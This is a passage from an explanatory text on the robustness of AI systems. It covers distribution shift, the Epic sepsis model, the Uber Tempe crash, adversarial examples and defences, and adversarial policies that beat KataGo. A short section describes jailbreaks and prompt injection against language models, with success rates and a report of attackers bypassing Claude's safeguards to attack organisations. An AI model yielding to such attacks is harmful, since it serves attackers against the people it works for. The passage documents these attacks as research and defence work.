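P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between training and use. Researchers name the main types after the part that changes:

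- In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The detector receives more night images, but the same image still has the same correct answer.
- In *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. One hospital has more patients with a disease than another, but those patients have the same symptoms in both.
- In *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes. A small payment to an unfamiliar shop used to be harmless, until thieves began to test stolen cards with such payments.

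Covariate shift can lower a model's accuracy even though the correct rule is unchanged. The model only approximates that rule, usually best where it had many training examples. It may also have learned a shortcut that works only on the training distribution.

Label shift can make an alarm much less useful even if the model distinguishes patients with a disease from those without it as well as before. Suppose an alarm goes off for 60% of patients with the disease and 12% of those without it. If 6.4% of patients have the disease, about 25% of alarms are correct: (0.6 × 0.064) / (0.6 × 0.064 + 0.12 × 0.936). If only 1.8% have it, about 8% are correct.

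This type of shift is easy to correct if the model produces probabilities and somebody knows the new frequency of the disease. The corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by the new odds of the disease in the population and divided by the old ones. A score of 30% at the first hospital would become about 10% at the second. The correction is wrong if the patients' symptoms also differ, and real shifts often combine both changes.

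### Measurements on images

Much of the early evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, including blur, snow and digital noise, to the test photographs at five strengths each. ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, was about 76% accurate on the clean photographs but averaged about 39% on the damaged ones, most of which people can still recognise.

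Damage that a computer adds is easy to control but may not resemble what happens in practice. WILDS, a collection that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, therefore gathers datasets with natural shifts, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras. One dataset contains microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals. A standard network correctly classified about 93% of new images from the hospitals in its training set, but about 70% of images from a hospital outside it. Accuracy on the outside hospital's images also varied by several percentage points between training runs that differed only in their random starting parameters, so the result of a single run depended partly on chance.

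In the same year, John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues compared many models on pairs of ordinary and shifted test sets. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on suitably scaled axes, the points often lay close to a straight line, so models with higher ordinary accuracy usually had higher accuracy under shift too. A replication of ImageNet's test set had given a similar result. Developers could therefore expect progress on ordinary benchmarks to help under shift, but most models on the line still lost accuracy when the data changed. The pattern also had exceptions, including the lymph node images, so it cannot replace a test at the new hospital.

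Training on broader data made some models more accurate under changed conditions than their ordinary test scores would predict. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and an older classifier trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test, but on sketches of the same categories, CLIP scored 60% and the older classifier 25%. When OpenAI's researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet photographs, its accuracy on the ordinary test rose by about nine points, but its average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. Alex Fang and colleagues later ran experiments and attributed most of CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training pictures.

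That explanation leaves some doubt about what CLIP's scores mean. The internet contains many sketches, so sketches were probably much closer to CLIP's training data than to the older classifier's. Broad pretraining may help mainly by making fewer things unfamiliar. This is valuable in practice, but it protects less against events that are also rare on the internet.

### Reworded and altered problems for language models

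Outsiders seldom know what a language model's training text contains, so one way to test it on unfamiliar problems is to alter known ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems, into templates with variable names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. The solution steps stayed the same, so a model that had memorised the public questions should do worse on the new versions than one that could work them out.

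Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated solution steps from their training data.

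Critics replied that many of the drops could be due to chance, mainly because the original set contains only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 88.0% on the originals and 82.1% on the variants. With only 100 questions, the 88.0% has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A simple comparison that includes this error makes the 5.9-point difference about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Treating the 88.0% as exact would make it about 12 standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under the assumptions of one group of critics, which they do not share.

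Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all with publicly available parameters. Their statistical method accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, so in effect it compares each question with its own variants. Eight models, including Phi-3.5-mini, showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests at the 5% level, so some of the effect is probably real. The results for the other 12 models don't prove that they were robust, because 100 original questions are too few to detect small drops in accuracy.

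The new questions also contained larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the two sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found a gap of 12 percentage points. After adjusting for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight cases. When they reworded the worked examples in the prompt or asked for code instead of prose, five of the eight models showed no significant effect under any of these prompts. Trouble with large numbers is still a lack of robustness, because a system for arithmetic should be able to handle them, but it isn't evidence that the models memorised questions.

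The original results table also gives identical scores on the variants for the basic and instruction-tuned versions of several models, even though their scores on the originals differ by as much as 17 points. Some of these entries are probably copying errors.

The results of a second test by Mirzadeh and colleagues are harder to attribute to chance. They added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, GPT-4o scored 63.1%. The best model in the study, o1-preview, scored 77.4% with them and 92.7% on the variants without them. For some models, accuracy did not recover even when the prompt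 included eight worked solutions to the same problem. Długosz and colleagues left this test out of their re-examination.

One objection is that school problems rarely contain useless information, so a reader who assumes that every clause matters is following a convention. Schoolchildren make similar mistakes, and without their scores on these questions it is difficult to say how far the models fell short of people. But the convention would not excuse these mistakes in practice, because medical records and contracts are full of details that are irrelevant to the question being asked.

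Later tests suggest that the type of alteration matters. For MATH-Perturb, published in 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues rewrote difficult competition problems. Some rewrites could still be solved by the original method, while others made small changes to the wording that required a different one. On the second kind, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for o1-mini and about 13 for a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the drop occurred because the new problems were harder, but the researchers also found models applying the original method where it no longer worked. Also in 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical examination questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by about 9 points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and by about 37 points for GPT-4o.

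All these models are now old. Queen and Zou found that many reported failures of capability no longer hold, so current models might not subtract the kiwis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic developed and validated the program on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

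*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The study measured how well the model's scores separated patients with sepsis from those without it, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and earlier work with health systems.

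According to Patient Safety Solutions, the program raised an alert for 18% of all patients at the threshold the hospital used, but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. About 840 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis triggered an alert, as did about 6,000 without it.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures reflects different definitions of the onset and timing of sepsis, as well as new patients. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan article, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the notation above, the meaning of y had changed, so P(y | x) changed too, even for patients with identical records. A hospital that took Epic's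 accuracy figure as a measure of early sepsis detection was misreading it.

The program also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so an alert based on such an order may come too late to be useful. The program's accuracy also varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs across external validations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good.

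In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train further on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The new version was better at every site, and its results roughly matched or exceeded what Epic had reported.

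The sepsis model still behaved differently from site to site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at any score of 14 or more, and another at 37 or more. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed more patients than expected. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct, so doctors and nurses had to deal with many false ones.

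The 60% figure also somewhat overstates the program's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who became septic in that hour. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If all of those count as missed, the share the program caught there falls from 60% to about 42%.

These studies document a failure mode and a hazard across hundreds of hospitals, but none establishes how many patients died or became sicker because of a missed or late alert. Doctors recognise many cases without the program, and Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

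### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the software's outputs almost moment by moment. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected the woman.

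| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
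| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in the dark, so the failure came afterwards. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as a vehicle following its lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the past positions. It did this several times as the woman walked steadily to the right, each time treating her as a new object with no history of movement.

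The designers had also not properly planned for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Neither a pedestrian with a bicycle nor a person crossing in the wrong place is especially unusual, but the combination was unusual enough that the classifier failed, and so did a design that depended on stable classifications.

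The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the software's braking limits, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

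By a rough calculation, a car at this speed needs a little over 40 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. The car was about 50 metres from the woman 2.6 seconds before the collision, when the software first classified her as a bicycle. A correct prediction at that moment, instead of another misclassification, could have prevented the collision without an emergency manoeuvre beyond those limits.

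The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

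Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was in control, without fully replacing them. Uber had reason to expect unreliable classification in an experimental system, but it became a hazard because there was no effective second protection. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision.

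### Self-driving cars since Tempe

Later self-driving cars have a much better record. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

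Waymo employs the researchers and has an obvious interest in the result, and the human figures have to be adjusted for unreported crashes and for the roads the taxis use. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses these worries because it counts liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have been expected to cause about 26. A difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of benchmark alone. But the result covers only Waymo's cars, on the streets and in the weather where the company has chosen to operate.

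Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison at these distances. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was below that of American drivers, then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 3 deaths would be expected over 275 million miles, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%.

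A system can have a good average record and still fail in particular situations, as the detector that was 96.6% accurate did. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses, about 20 times in Austin alone by the school district's count. Human drivers also do this, but a fault in shared software recurs in every car until the company corrects it. Hendrycks and colleagues use stop signs to explain why developers cannot list all such situations beforehand. A stop sign can be tilted, hidden or printed on a shirt, and a driver should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but together they are common enough that a fleet will encounter some every day.

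### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and abstaining

A system that cannot handle every situation might at least detect the ones it is likely to get wrong. The simplest method is to flag an input as doubtful when the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any answer, is below a threshold. Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples, usually by comparing features that the network computes rather than raw pixels.

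A classifier's confidence is least reliable for inputs unlike its training data, which is where users most need it to be reliable. A simple two-class classifier calculates the probability of the first class as 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a weighted sum of the input's features. The boundary between the classes is at s = 0. As an input moves away from that boundary, the probability approaches 0 or 1, even if no training examples lay in that direction. A mole classifier can therefore give a photograph of a shoe a 99% probability of being malignant. Steimers and Schneider (2022) explain in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* that distance from the boundary is a guide to reliability only where training data are plentiful.

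Measuring the distance to the training examples helps with shoes but causes false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 images, it will flag 95 unfamiliar and 4,995 ordinary ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false. People who receive these alarms soon learn to ignore them. If the developer raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the detector misses more unfamiliar images. Uber faced the same trade-off when it inserted the one-second pause.

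Once the software has flagged a case, it needs a safe way to respond. *Abstention* means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a fallback. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that works next to people and must move to a safe position before requesting help. Designers describe an abstaining system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. A radiology program might read the clearest 80% of scans and leave the other 20% to a doctor. This works well if the program's errors are concentrated in that 20%. When conditions shift, the program may start making errors on scans it reads confidently, or its confidence may fall on all scans, leaving the doctor with far more than the hospital planned for.

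Something like this happened to Waymo in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The company said that its taxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. Each request was cautious by itself, but the power cut prompted so many at once that answers came late, and stationary taxis added to the congestion. In Tempe, the software left the emergency to the person in the driver's seat, who was not looking at the road.

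Another precaution is to keep a system out of unfamiliar conditions. Engineers call the speeds, roads and weather for which they have designed a vehicle its *operational design domain*. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists inadequate specification of this domain as a hazard. Uber's limits for testing in Tempe excluded highways, heavy rain and speeds above 45 miles per hour, but did not restrict lighting conditions. Such limits work best for conditions that designers can name in advance and sensors can measure, unlike the unexpected actions of pedestrians.

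### Monitoring and retraining

Conditions can also change gradually after a system enters use, which Schnitzer and colleagues call data drift. The easiest form of monitoring compares new inputs with the training inputs, for example by tracking the average brightness of images or by computing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for patients' ages every month. This can detect covariate shift before anybody knows the correct answers, but it misses pure concept shift, in which the inputs look the same and the correct answers for them have changed. With enough data, it will also detect many differences that don't affect accuracy.

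Monitoring accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, which may come late or in small numbers. If a hospital has seen 50 sepsis cases since it installed an alarm, and the alarm caught 30 of them, the estimate that it catches 60% of cases has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a fall to 50% could go unnoticed for a long time.

The system may also affect the data used to evaluate it. Under Wong, Currey and colleagues' clinical definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to appear correct. The researchers checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version was introduced. They found no significant difference, though opposite effects could have cancelled out. The definition also leaves out septic patients whom nobody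 recognised or treated, for whom an alert would have been most useful.

When monitoring reveals a problem, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data from the place where it is used. The improvement in Epic's second version is encouraging, but Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis. All four health systems fine-tuned the new version before use, so Wong, Currey and colleagues cannot tell how it would perform without local training. A small hospital with few past cases may not be able to fine-tune it well.

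Retraining helps least with rare events, because one crash supplies only one example. After the Tempe crash, Uber mostly changed rules that its engineers had written rather than adding new training data. Retraining can also make a model worse on cases it used to handle, so the earlier accuracy figures no longer apply and the new version needs testing under both old and new conditions.

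## Adversarial inputs: errors produced on purpose

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model err, whereas nobody arranged the conditions in which Epic's sepsis model and Uber's test car failed. In the most studied version, the attacker looks for the most damaging change within a small limit. For a photograph, the attacker might be allowed to shift each colour value by at most 8 of its 256 levels, which most people would not notice. Accuracy under attack is the share of test photographs that the classifier still gets right after the attacker has altered each one.

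An ordinary test cannot measure how vulnerable a classifier is to adversarial inputs, because it samples inputs as they naturally occur. Even if only one permitted change in a billion causes an error, an attacker who can find that change will succeed every time.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of a robust classifier as one formula:

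min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct answer.
- δ is the change that the attacker adds to x, and S is the set of permitted changes.
- L is the loss on the altered input.
- E is the average over cases from the training distribution.

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who chooses the permitted change δ that makes the loss highest. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses parameters that keep even that loss low. Ordinary training minimises the same average with δ fixed at zero. *Adversarial training* minimises the whole formula as nearly as it can.

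Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the software approaches it in steps. At each step, it works out whether increasing each pixel slightly would raise the loss, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were very similar. This suggests that the search seldom misses a change that would raise the loss much more.

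### Why small changes add up

Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by 0.1. If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the score rises by 1.0. If the attacker picks each direction at random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total change is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03.

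If the model answers "malignant" for scores above zero, the attack reverses its answer for a photograph that scores −0.5. Random noise of the same size would do so only if its effect on the score were about 16 standard deviations from average.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of the argument. For n inputs with weights of average size m, an attack that changes each input by ε moves the score by εmn. A random pattern of changes of the same size typically moves it by about εm√n, so the attack is √n times as strong. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388. A larger picture has more inputs, so the attack can move the score further without changing any single pixel more.

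Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this linear model. They tested this by changing every pixel by ε, in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the altered digits wrong, although people could still read them. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training that network on randomly noisy digits hardly helped, as expected from the arithmetic, but training it on altered digits cut its error rate on them to 17.9%.

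The attack's success does not prove the explanation. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that some linear classifiers do not have the problem. The score of the unaltered picture may also grow with the number of inputs, which would make a change of 1.0 matter less. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements on deep networks, which consist of many linear pieces joined together. A picture and its altered version usually lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the attack's direction than in random ones. The arithmetic shows how tiny changes can be enough, but it doesn't establish why trained networks respond to them.

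### Predictive features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed another explanation, that the changes alter real patterns in the data that people do not perceive. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct answer, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn faint textures as readily as an animal's ears and tail.

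Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

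To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all the pictures in a class, such as dogs, received the same wrong label. A network that learned only the visible shapes would get nearly every test picture wrong, but the trained network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned something from the alterations that also helps identify ordinary pictures.

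This result also explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Networks trained on similar data learn similar faint features.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial inputs can have other causes, because another researcher had constructed some that were useless for training a new network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of parameters. Critics also dispute what the features are. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), they are much less useful to networks that learn without labels, so they may be specific to one way of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the features are small parts of things people see, such as a cat's whiskers.

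The linear and feature explanations are compatible, because many small changes can imitate a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. If the vulnerable features are predictive, as the feature explanation holds, a network that stops using them may lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### What adversarial training costs

Mądry and colleagues' best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. An ordinary network scores close to zero under such an attack. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from about 95% to 87%.

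Later work improved both figures. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used a much larger network and a great deal of synthetic training data. They reported 94% on unaltered pictures, where the best ordinary classifiers exceed 99%, and about 74% under a stronger set of attacks, so about a quarter of the pictures in a simple ten-class task were still open to attack. They also estimated that people would score only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some attacks really make a picture look like something else.

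Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary classifier is right on 99% of normal inputs and no attacked ones, while a robust classifier is right on 94% of normal inputs and 74% of attacked ones. The robust one makes fewer errors overall only if attackers supply more than about 6% of the inputs. A bank may reasonably want it even if attacks are rarer than that, since an attacker will choose the most expensive errors.

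Making a classifier robust does not necessarily reduce its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile.

A defence can also look stronger than it is if its designers test it only against old attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and wrote new attacks that defeated six completely and one partly. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another example, from software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut successful attacks on one weak point by 96% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points. A newly trained attacker then found another weak point.

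### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. The main method for large networks, *randomized smoothing*, makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If one answer is far more common than the others, a small change to the input cannot alter enough of the classifications to change the result.

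*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, gives the guaranteed radius as

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winner's share of the votes, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64. More noise can give a larger radius, but it makes the copies harder to classify.

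On ImageNet, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test photographs in 2019 for a radius of 0.5, and Carlini and colleagues reached 71% in 2022. The radius is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who spreads a length of 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a photograph changes each by only 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of one brightness level. The certificate also does not cover rotating the picture or putting a large sticker on the object. *Position* therefore argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

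Within its limits, a certificate tends to understate robustness. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because the attacks targeted a substitute model and the measured figure left out inputs that the classifier already got wrong. Classifying hundreds or thousands of noisy copies is slow, and *RRISE* (2026) presents a faster way to estimate the radius.

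### Go programs that lose to weak players

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) beat KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go. They trained an adversary by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo many times. The adversary could check how KataGo's network evaluated any position, but had no access to its parameters. The attack worked even though robustness seems easy to achieve in Go, since the best programs are far stronger than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent.

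Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points. A simple rule about passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

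The second adversary won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a superhuman setting, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. The adversary was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

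In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. The old adversary soon lost all 50 test games against an updated network with modest search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, using a slightly different ring of stones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program.

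| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's continued training on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 65,536 | 42% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design | 65,536 | 78% |

All three adversaries exploited rings. KataGo and the program from the nine-round defence had trained on many ring positions but apparently had not learned the general idea, which people pick up easily. The vision transformer had no such training, but its losses suggest that the weakness does not come from KataGo's type of network. Another adversary used no ring. It beat a KataGo network from December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 steps by getting it to give away two stones at a bad moment.

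The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 steps, but in 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and networks released since May 2024 may do better. But these results are strong evidence that becoming very good on average does not by itself make a system robust.

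### Attacks on language models

The formula with a set S of small changes fits chatbots poorly, because an attacker can type anything. Evaluators therefore count how often attacks succeed. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to provide what its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model reads for someone else, such as a web page.

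In January 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that 86% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against one with added filters. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by about 24%. In January 2026 the company reported that testers had made about 198,000 attempts against a later version of the filters and found one high-risk weakness. The two results are not directly comparable, and both come from the developer.

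A low success rate per attempt can be misleading when attackers can keep trying. In a 2025 competition supported by the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tested. The time they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart, so the defences, as in Go, made attacks harder but didn't stop them.

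### Attacks outside the laboratory

Sceptics can fairly say that criminals have little use for invisible changes to pixels. In 2019 researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used small stickers on a road to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the wrong lane, but there appears to be no public record of anyone causing a crash this way. Removing a stop sign would be an easier way to cause one. In the 2022 paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector and found mostly simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

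Those pages were still adversarial inputs in the broad sense, and they worked. Chinese prosecutors said in 2021 that two people in Shanghai had used manipulated photographs to pass a face recognition check and issue false tax invoices worth about $76 million. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had bypassed Claude's safeguards and used it to try to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases.

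The objection therefore holds for tiny pixel changes but not for deliberate attacks in general. Real attackers use whatever works, so a high score against changes of 8 brightness levels is weak evidence that a face recognition system will stop a fraudster with an edited photograph.

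## Inflexible learning: dependence on large and specific training sets

KataGo's developer answered the ring attack with more training games, and hospitals adapt Epic's sepsis model by training it on their own past patients. Such repairs depend on how readily the system learns from new data. *Inflexible learning*, the third risk on Marcus and Davis's list, combines three claims about this:

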